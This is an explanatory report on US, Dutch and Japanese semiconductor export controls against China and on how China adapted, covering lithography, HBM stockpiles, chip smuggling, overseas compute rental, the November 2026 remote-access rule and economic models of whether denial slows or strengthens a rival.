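# China's Adaptation to Semiconductor Export Restrictions and the Prospect of Technological Independence

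## What has been denied to China, and why does it matter for making chips?

Semiconductor export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed chips, chipmaking machines, software or services to a country or company, or require a licence for it. The United States has used them against individual Chinese companies since 2018 and against China as a whole since October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that Chinese factories struggle to replace, have since adopted their own controls. The official reason is security. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, argued that the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. China's government rejects the controls as coercion and has made domestic substitutes a national priority.

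Such a policy can delay China, so that it reaches a given capability later than it would have without the controls. At the same time, it can redirect Chinese money, talent and orders to domestic suppliers or to different technical routes. If redirection went far enough, it would end in technological independence, which is the ability to make the chips a country needs, in commercial volume, without foreign machines, parts, materials or software. Even then, China's chips could be worse than the best foreign ones. How far away independence is depends on how many steps in making a chip still need a foreign supplier.

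### The path of one AI chip

Nvidia's engineers in California used electronic design automation software to lay out the 80 billion transistors of the H100, a chip released in 2022 that analysts now use as a unit of computing capacity. Nearly all designers of advanced chips buy this software from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, or from the German-owned Siemens EDA. Foundries, which manufacture chips for companies such as Nvidia that own no factories, tune the software to confidential data about their own processes. A Chinese company developing rival software therefore needs a foundry's cooperation as well as good code. The US government halted sales of the software to China in May 2025 and allowed them again in July.

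The finished design goes to TSMC in Taiwan, the largest foundry, which makes the H100 on a version of its 5 nm process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing. A smaller label means denser transistors, but the label no longer measures anything on the chip. At TSMC's 5 nm node, for example, the closest wires are roughly 30 nm apart. Only Samsung and Intel work near TSMC's level. A newcomer can buy the same machines and still fail, because much of a foundry's advantage comes from its yield, the share of its chips that work.

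Large chips have a lower yield, the share of chips that work, than small ones. If defects fall at random, yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre yields about 90%, while a chip the size of the H100, at 8.1 square centimetres, yields about 44%. If the number of defects doubles, the yields fall to 82% and 20%. Designers reduce the loss by building in spares (Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processor blocks switched on), but a foundry that makes phone chips at an acceptable yield may still lose most of its AI chips.

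The hardest machines to replace are those for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. A standard formula gives the finest line a machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k × λ / NA

Half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, equals kλ/NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on process skill and cannot go below 0.25. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use 193 nm light and put a layer of water under the lens, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they print a half-pitch of about 43 nm. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, and the same k gives about 12 nm.

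An EUV machine can print wires 30 nm apart in one exposure, while an immersion DUV machine has to build them from three or four interleaved patterns. Foundries have made 7 nm chips this way, and 5 nm is possible at high cost, but each extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers yield. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines. The machines make the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second, and guide it with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. ASML and its partners took about two decades to turn this into a product. ASML also dominates immersion DUV, where Japan's Nikon is the only other established supplier.

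Between exposures, other machines deposit thin films on the wafer and etch the pattern into them. Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in these machines, and the American company KLA leads in the inspection tools that find defects. These markets have more suppliers than lithography, and the work is divided among many separate tools, so a challenger can enter with one tool at a time. A factory cut off from EUV has to print in several passes, each with its own round of deposition and etching, so it needs more deposition and etching machines than a factory that has EUV.

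An AI processor also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips, joined by vertical wires through the silicon and placed beside the processor. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply almost all the world's HBM, and each had decades of experience making ordinary memory before it made HBM. The last step is packaging, in which TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a slice of silicon with much finer wiring than a circuit board. China has large packaging companies, so it can replace this step more easily than memory or lithography.

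A chip cannot be made if any step in its production is missing. A government that wants to deny chips to a rival can therefore focus on the steps with the fewest suppliers, and American policy moved in stages towards targeting them.

### From single companies to a whole country

The first target was ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling to it for seven years, because ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Washington lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine and $400 million in escrow. Other Chinese companies could still buy from American suppliers, but they had seen how quickly losing American parts could halt a large manufacturer.

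In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest technology company, on the Entity List, a register of organisations to which sales need a licence. That cut off most direct American supplies, but TSMC kept making Huawei-designed chips in Taiwan. The department stopped this in May and August 2020 with a foreign direct product rule, by which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced foundry uses American tools, so the rule covered TSMC, which stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei's remaining option was SMIC, China's largest foundry. The department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but refused licences by default only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Most chipmaking machines work for both older and newer nodes, so SMIC could still buy most of what it needed.

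By then, SMIC had lost access to EUV machines. It had ordered one from ASML in 2018, but in 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, let ASML's export licence lapse. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers could still buy immersion DUV machines, which offered a slower way to make 7 nm chips.

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes American export rules, extended its restrictions from individual companies to China as a whole. It required licences for AI chips above set levels of computing power and link speed, for equipment going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below or advanced memory, and for the work of American citizens and residents in such factories. The rules had two gaps from the start. Nvidia slowed the links on its chips and legally sold the modified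 versions in China, and Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still ship many machines that their American competitors could not.

The second gap narrowed in 2023. In July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, without naming China. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines in September, citing national security, and added two older models in September 2024. Chinese buyers had months of warning before the 2023 rules took effect, but the 2024 Dutch addition took effect the day after it was published. ASML's engineers could still maintain the machines that Chinese factories already owned.

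In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of a chip's link speed with tests of its total computing power and computing power per unit of chip area, so slowing the links no longer avoided the controls. For some chips just under the main limit, the exporter must notify the government, which decides within 25 days whether the sale may proceed or needs a licence (National Law Review, 2023). The revised rules still allowed chips that combined modest computing power with fast memory, including the H20, which Nvidia designed for China.

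The controls did not cover memory until BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), announced on 2 December, added a licence requirement for HBM, including HBM made in South Korea. The same package restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 more organisations to the Entity List. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons. BIS exempted equipment from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, and did not add CXMT, China's leading maker of the memory chips that go into HBM stacks, to the Entity List.

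In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration targeted chip orders that reach foreign foundries through intermediaries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to treat an advanced logic chip as a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued the same month, extended licensing for AI chips worldwide, which BIS called "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

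### The rules of 2026

American policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In June it tightened policy again by confirming that a Chinese-headquartered company needs a licence for advanced chips even when its data centre is in a third country (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

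Such a company could still rent computing power through the cloud. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing this service fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese AI developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia, for example, on chips that no one could lawfully ship to Beijing without a licence.

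BIS filed a rule on 16 November 2026, effective three days later, to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. After the chips are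 sold, an owner who turns over a data centre to a large Chinese customer may also need a licence for that change of use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk that the chips would be diverted to China. The rule narrows the ways foundries and packaging companies can show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip, and it formally repeals most of the January 2025 framework.

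Much remains legal. A Chinese company can rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. HBM sold on its own falls outside the new data-centre control, though the December 2024 licence requirement still covers it. Operators that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's legal basis is also narrower than BIS's announcement suggests, because the rule restricts the supply of chips to certain data centres and does not declare remote access itself an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old exemption for cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

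The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Xinhua reported in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). He accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far and of suppressing China's high-tech industries, and promised unspecified "necessary steps".

The November rule concerns the use of finished chips. The main proposal for controlling the machines that make them is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment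 "from the United States or our partners that they cannot build themselves", according to Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). That wording implies that the case for controlling a machine weakens once China can build its own.

Ricketts and his co-sponsors point to two loopholes in the present controls. The controls depend largely on which company or factory is buying, so a machine barred from one Chinese plant may lawfully go to another. Foreign engineers can also service much of the equipment already in China. Manufacturing Dive reported that their bill, as introduced, covered immersion DUV machines and singled out Huawei and SMIC. It gave US agencies 60 days to list the equipment and factories concerned, and the Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate matching country-wide controls with the Netherlands and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress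 moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

The Dutch government has promised to do everything it can to stop the bill because it believes the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. It also has money at stake. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology site IO+, estimates that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Chinese customers account for about a fifth of the company's revenue. On the morning of 8 December 2026, that second article still said a delay was possible, because Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the proposal too broad and thought it might be left out of the annual defence bill.

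A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes a version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that Congress had softened the original act but that the text would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would also bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House could vote within days, but the tools remain on sale to China until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

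## How can denial slow a rival and strengthen it at the same time?

A Chinese factory that cannot get a foreign machine loses output from the day the machine was due. The Chinese toolmaker that wins the order instead may need years to build something as good. The same ban can therefore reduce China's usable capability (the best products the country can obtain from any source) at once, and may later raise its domestic capability (the best products its own companies can make).

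### What the restricted country loses

Buyers have to settle for weaker products or pay smugglers and intermediaries more for the restricted ones. Manufacturing also costs more, for example when a foundry has to make 7 nm chips without EUV.

Losing contact with foreign engineers does damage more slowly. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) used industry data for 2004 to 2019 to estimate how chipmakers' costs fall with experience, and found strong evidence that experience gained in one country lowers costs in others. They suspect that much of this knowledge spreads through customers and suppliers who work with foundries in several countries, though their data cannot show how it spreads. Companies can also withhold this knowledge. The researchers found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without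 substantial foreign technology. They think this explains why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to those of other Asian economies.

A country also learns from the goods it buys. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, measured this with patent citations from 1996 to 2019. In their main estimate, the knowledge a country receives from a supplier is proportional to that supplier's share of its purchases, raised to the power 0.307. If the share halves, the flow of knowledge falls by about 19%, and if the share drops to zero, the flow stops. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a working paper on export controls, finds that technology flows between countries are far more sensitive to political distance than trade in goods is, so licensing may suffer more.

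China may need foreign science less than it once did. According to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), Chinese patents were more likely by 2025 to connect to Chinese research than to research from any other country. But that is evidence about published science. Visiting engineers bring the machine settings that give a factory a high yield, which companies rarely publish.

### What it gains

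For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but the results were disappointing because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave these companies their own reason to switch, since Washington might cut off a foreign supplier at any time. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this change among customers as more important than the added push the controls gave to government policy. The result is captive demand, in which buyers choose domestic suppliers because a ban or official pressure rules out foreign ones.

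Orders matter because chipmakers learn by producing. Goldberg and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 22%, which by the usual definition means that a producer's unit costs fall by 22% each time its total past output doubles. At that rate, three doublings would cut unit costs by slightly more than half. Without a ban, many of the Chinese suppliers' orders would have gone to foreign companies, which would have gained that experience instead.

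Customers who cannot buy elsewhere also keep weak suppliers in business. In *A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021), sanctions on a supply chain's choke points draw less productive firms into the market. Some of these firms may improve with experience, while others may survive only while the ban lasts.

A ban can also change what engineers work on. The British economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when something becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an effect economists call induced innovation. For a Chinese AI company short of fast chips, this might mean writing software that needs less computing power or linking many slower chips together. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* that Chinese companies did more research after a 2007 American rule restricted their imports.

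State money can keep a supplier in business through the years when its products are too poor to sell at a profit. A ban makes that spending easier to justify, but money alone had not led Chinese chipmakers to use Chinese machines. CSIS estimates that the industry has received $150 billion in public funding since 2014, but says that its use of domestic equipment remained limited through 2021.

### An invented example

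Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country can import products one generation behind the world's best. Its own industry is five generations behind and narrows the gap by 0.1 of a generation a year. A rival then bans the exports. The country must now use its own products, but its industry gains customers and money, and narrows the gap by 0.4 of a generation a year.

On the first day of the ban, the country's usable capability drops from one generation behind to five. It recovers to three behind after five years and one behind after ten, the same position imports would have maintained. By then its domestic industry is also one generation behind, whereas without the ban it would have been four behind. Over the decade, the ban has reduced the country's usable capability by an average of two generations and ended its dependence on imports.

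The result depends heavily on the closing rate. Under the ban, the country starts four generations behind where it would be with imports, so the time it needs to recover is four divided by the closing rate.

| Generations closed per year under the ban | Generations behind after ten years | Years until domestic products match the lost imports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 20 |
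| 0.4 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8 |

At a rate of 0.2, the ban has both slowed and strengthened the country after ten years. Its users are two generations behind where they would have been without the ban, while its industry is one generation ahead. At 0.1, the industry gains nothing. The rate could be 0.05 if the loss of foreign knowledge outweighed the new orders, and the ban would then hold back the industry too.

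Assuming a constant rate favors the restricted country, because the last steps are usually the hardest. If its industry closed the gap by 0.4 generations a year until it was two generations behind, and by 0.1 a year after that, it would need 17.5 years to match the lost imports. An obstacle such as EUV lithography could cause such a slowdown.

### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman, a German-born economist, gave the classic account of such dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that the more a country gains from trade with a partner, the more that partner can threaten to take away. In the invented example, the partner can threaten to take away four generations at the start, still three after ten years of imports, but none after ten years of denial.

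Hirschman later criticised his own book for treating dependence as too stable. In his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*, he argued that the dependent country has more at stake than the dominant one, so it will often work harder to escape than the dominant country will to prevent it.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) formalise the argument in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a dominant country's power over a customer is the difference between what the customer earns with access to its products and what it earns without them. Economies of scale widen this difference, since a supplier that serves the whole world is cheaper and better than a local one. Other governments foresee the pressure and subsidise domestic alternatives. In the simplest version, which concerns payment systems, every other country abandons the dominant country's system, and all end up poorer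 than if nobody had used coercion or prepared for it.

Power also rises steeply as a supplier approaches a monopoly. In the standard production function behind their measure, losing a supplier with share *s* of a buyer's spending multiplies the buyer's cost as follows, if other prices stay the same:

cost multiplier = (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily the buyer can substitute one product for another. With σ set at 5 for illustration, losing a supplier that accounts for 85% of spending raises the buyer's cost by 61%, and losing one that accounts for 95% raises it by 111%. If the supplier's share is 100%, as ASML's is in EUV machines, the increase has no limit. Even a poor Chinese alternative would therefore matter, because taking the first 5 or 10% of the market would remove a large part of the supplier's power.

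Clayton and colleagues find that a dominant country keeps more of its power if it commits to limiting its coercion, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. The United States would struggle to convince China of such a promise after its quick reversals over ZTE in 2018 and chip design software in 2025. Denial also differs from coercion, in which a government only threatens to withhold a technology in order to win concessions. A government that actually withholds the technology cannot use the threat again once the other country has a substitute.

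### When each effect dominates

A restricted country should lose more than it gains in the first years of a ban, and for much longer where the product has a single maker and no usable substitute. Gains should come sooner where domestic suppliers already sell a passable product and can improve it with each order. Etching machines fit that description much better than EUV machines do. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) judges a restricted country's resilience by its own capabilities and by the other partners it can turn to. China has stronger capabilities than most countries that have faced such bans. Its access to other partners depends on how closely the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea follow Washington.

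The effect also depends on which step of production the ban covers. A ban on finished AI chips gives Chinese chip designers captive customers, and if Chinese foundries can still buy foreign machines, the designers keep much of the foreign technology they need to serve those customers. A ban on machines raises the designers' costs and makes the foundries captive customers of Chinese toolmakers, who start further behind their foreign rivals than the designers do.

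Companies must also expect the ban to last before they invest in substitutes. A toolmaker with a five-year project to develop a substitute loses its money if the foreign machine comes back on sale in the fourth year. *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2025) accounts for such expectations in a model where one government tries to influence another country's research. Switching controls on and off might discourage Chinese investment by creating uncertainty, but Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, warned in 2026 that it risks "the worst of both worlds", because China gets advanced technology from time to time while American companies lose a stable incentive to invest in research.

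Ma and colleagues estimated whether added Chinese research would make up for the foreign knowledge lost to export controls. They simulated American controls as a 30% tax on exports to China in six sectors with civilian and military uses, and compared the long-run results with those without the tax. Chinese research spending rose by 0.8% in chemicals and 0.4% in machinery, but technology fell by 0.9% and 0.7% in those sectors because less knowledge came in from abroad. In computers and electronics, the sector that includes chips, research spending fell by 1.2% and technology by 2.2%. The one exception was transport equipment other than cars, where research spending rose by 7.2% and technology by 0.8%.

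Stricter controls did more damage in this simulation. A 100% tax lowered Chinese technology in all six sectors, including by 4.6% in computers and electronics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model with a conflicting result, in which overly strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation and overly loose ones encourage evasion. The simulation leaves out two of the forces most likely to help China. Companies advance through research and imported knowledge but gain nothing separately from production experience, and the Chinese government does not respond with new subsidies. The sectors are also far too broad to show what happens when one machine becomes unavailable. The simulation is good evidence that lost knowledge can outweigh added research, but weak evidence about how the contest in chipmaking will end.

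### Delay compared with what?

Measuring a delay requires knowing when the country would have reached the same capability without the controls, which nobody can observe. Redirection is hard to measure for the same reason, because only the money, talent and orders that would otherwise have gone elsewhere count as an effect of the controls.

China's government was pursuing self-sufficiency long before October 2022, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the controls from that of earlier policy. Its drive of 2014 and 2015 set a target of supplying 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but the actual share that year was about 30%, according to CSIS. In chipmaking machines, Chinese companies held 10–15% of the domestic market before the controls tightened and 35% in 2025. CSIS attributes this shift to the controls, and the timing fits, but eight years of earlier subsidies may also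 have been starting to produce results.

The assumption matters a lot in the invented example, where the domestic industry would close 0.1 of a generation a year without a ban. If state funding alone would have raised that rate to 0.3, the industry would have been two generations behind after ten years even without a ban, and the ban would account for one generation of progress instead of three.

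The answer also depends on whether one measures absolute progress or the gap to the frontier, which keeps moving. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, they become about 127 times as fast in a decade. If a country's own chips became 50 times as fast over the same decade, the ratio of Nvidia's speed to theirs would still grow to about two and a half times what it was at the start.

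Export controls can also slow American progress, because lost sales to China leave American companies with less to spend on research. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, the 30% tax reduced American research in computers and electronics by 1.1%, but American technology in that sector fell by only 0.1%. Both countries ended up with worse technology, though the American lead grew. In a revised version, Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) again found that the controls slow progress in both countries.

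The localisation rate, the share of chip purchases that domestic companies supply, can also mislead because it can rise while the total supply falls. For example, a country might use 100 chips a year and make 20 of them. If a ban removes the 80 imports and domestic output rises to 30, the rate jumps from 20% to 100%, although the country has 70% fewer chips. The rate also does not account for quality, since a chip with a fifth of the speed still counts as one chip.

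Independence also differs from parity, which means matching the best foreign products in both quality and quantity. A country that makes all its own 28 nm chips on its own machines is independent at 28 nm but far from parity. A Chinese AI chip that matched Nvidia's best but was made on Dutch and American machines would be close to parity in quality, though its maker would still depend on foreign suppliers.

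## How did China limit the early damage?

### The first losses

Huawei lost the most in the shortest time. When Washington put it on the Entity List, 33 of its 92 core suppliers were American, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. Huawei had stockpiled American parts beforehand, and it kept growing through 2019. But it could not replace TSMC, and after the May 2020 rule it had only four months, until the September cut-off, to collect as many processors as TSMC could make.

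Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021. Part of the fall came from selling Honor, a cheaper brand that had shipped more than 70 million phones a year. Huawei sold it in November 2020 so that Honor could buy chips again. In 2021 Huawei's revenue from consumer products halved, and its total revenue fell by 29%. Its new phones used processors from the American company Qualcomm, which the US government had licensed to sell Huawei only versions without 5G. Huawei went almost three years without a new advanced phone processor of its own, until SMIC made one on a 7 nm process in 2023. TSMC had introduced its 7 nm node in 2018, so MERICS puts SMIC roughly five years behind TSMC.

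TSMC hardly suffered from losing Huawei, which had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019. Other customers took over the capacity, and TSMC's revenue grew by about a quarter in 2020. TSMC also stopped taking orders from Phytium, a Chinese processor designer, in 2021, and suspended work for Biren, a Chinese AI chip start-up, after the October 2022 controls.

Those controls also interrupted equipment service. Within days, American toolmakers withdrew engineers from YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. YMTC reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff a few months later. A factory can run for a while without service engineers, but its machines drift out of adjustment and its spare parts run out.

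### Stocks of processors and memory

Huawei built up large stocks of processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) and HBM for its Ascend AI chips. Each Ascend 910C combines two dies with eight stacks of HBM.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls, enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts the number of dies at over two million. SMIC's yields were still poor, and Patel and colleagues think Huawei would have made far fewer AI chips in 2024 and 2025 without the TSMC dies.

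China acquired much of the memory legally. Washington announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China, more than half of the 13 million that Patel and colleagues think China obtained from all suppliers.

Thirteen million stacks would equip 1.6 million 910Cs. That was roughly two years of output, since Huawei was on course to ship about 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Huawei had already used part of the stock in 2024. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year and the TSMC dies by the middle of 2026. Huawei would then depend on CXMT for HBM, and they thought CXMT could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. Patel and colleagues favour stricter HBM controls, and a forecast of shortage supports their case.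 But China's negotiators seem to have made a similar judgement, because in the 2025 trade talks they asked Washington to relax its HBM controls and did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

### Machines bought early

Huawei used up part of its stock with every Ascend chip it sold, but a chipmaking machine bought early can keep producing for decades. Chinese chipmakers had good opportunities to buy early because Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American equipment controls about six months later, or never. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies rushing to order years' worth of equipment during these gaps. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List, though it was not. The stockpile would let it add production lines later even if foreign sales stopped.

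China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024 as Chinese chipmakers stockpiled machines, before falling back to about a fifth. Some of the increase also came from old Chinese orders that ASML had been too busy to deliver. Memory makers such as CXMT could still buy older models of the immersion DUV machines they use to print their finest layers. ASML does not break down its Chinese sales by customer, so nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many machines the memory makers hold in reserve.

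Lithography machines can run for 20 years or more with regular maintenance. How long China's stockpiled equipment lasts therefore depends on spare parts and service, which is why the sponsors of the MATCH Act want to restrict servicing as well as sales. A shortage of any one type of machine also limits how far the stockpile can support expansion. For example, a factory with enough lithography machines may still need more inspection tools before it can expand.

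### Chips that China could buy legally

From the start, Chinese AI companies could legally buy modified Nvidia chips. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, was on sale for nearly seven months before Washington banned it. IFP reports that China's DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but its memory is larger and faster, which makes it much better at running AI models than at training them.

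Nvidia legally delivered about one million AI processors to China in 2024, according to estimates cited in Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs that year. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2024 shipments higher, at 507,000, about half of Nvidia's total. China gained less computing power from Nvidia than these counts suggest, because a million H20s would have the rated speed of only about 150,000 H100s.

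This supply depended on both governments' approval. Washington halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to resume them in July. Its January 2026 rule on the H200 was far more permissive, because the H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the Washington policy institute IAPS, estimates that the rule's cap of half of US sales would have let in about 890,000 chips of that class. By then the Chinese government was the obstacle, as it was urging companies to buy Chinese chips. In early November 2026 it was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it holds some US licences.

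### Illegal imports

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because analysts have to infer most of it from known cases. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total through 2025 was between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

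The low end of Epoch AI's range is close to the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations already document. The high end depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. If that figure includes servers and cooling, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, it equals about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. Smuggled chips probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than the H20 did, but they were expensive. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

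### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips located abroad without an export licence or smuggling. Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used around 2,300 advanced chips remotely. Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms by November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

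Chinese companies were planning to rent much more computing power abroad. Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress projected that the overseas capacity they could use would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. For comparison, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an estimate of 2.7 million for all the computing power available to China, including rented chips. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that the institute expected overseas capacity to make up about a third of China's total by the end of 2027. That implies a total of around 8.5 million, so China's whole supply would also have had to grow quickly.

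Nvidia was already limiting these rentals before the government acted. Downing reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51% for customers from outside China. The government's rule on remote access took effect ten days later, but existing operators are still in a grace period, so the evidence so far is mostly companies' expectations and decisions about future projects.

Martin Lau, president of Tencent, which owns China's largest messaging app, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train. But Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected no effect on its cloud business, because existing models could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026).

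Alibaba kept its target of $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the rule would affect products in 2027. Growth in cloud revenue, 53% in the latest quarter, could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. Kok and colleagues report that Wu also said Alibaba might scale back its long-term plans for new data centres. He claimed that chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, can already train the largest models, but he does not expect production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives Wu a reason to praise its chips.

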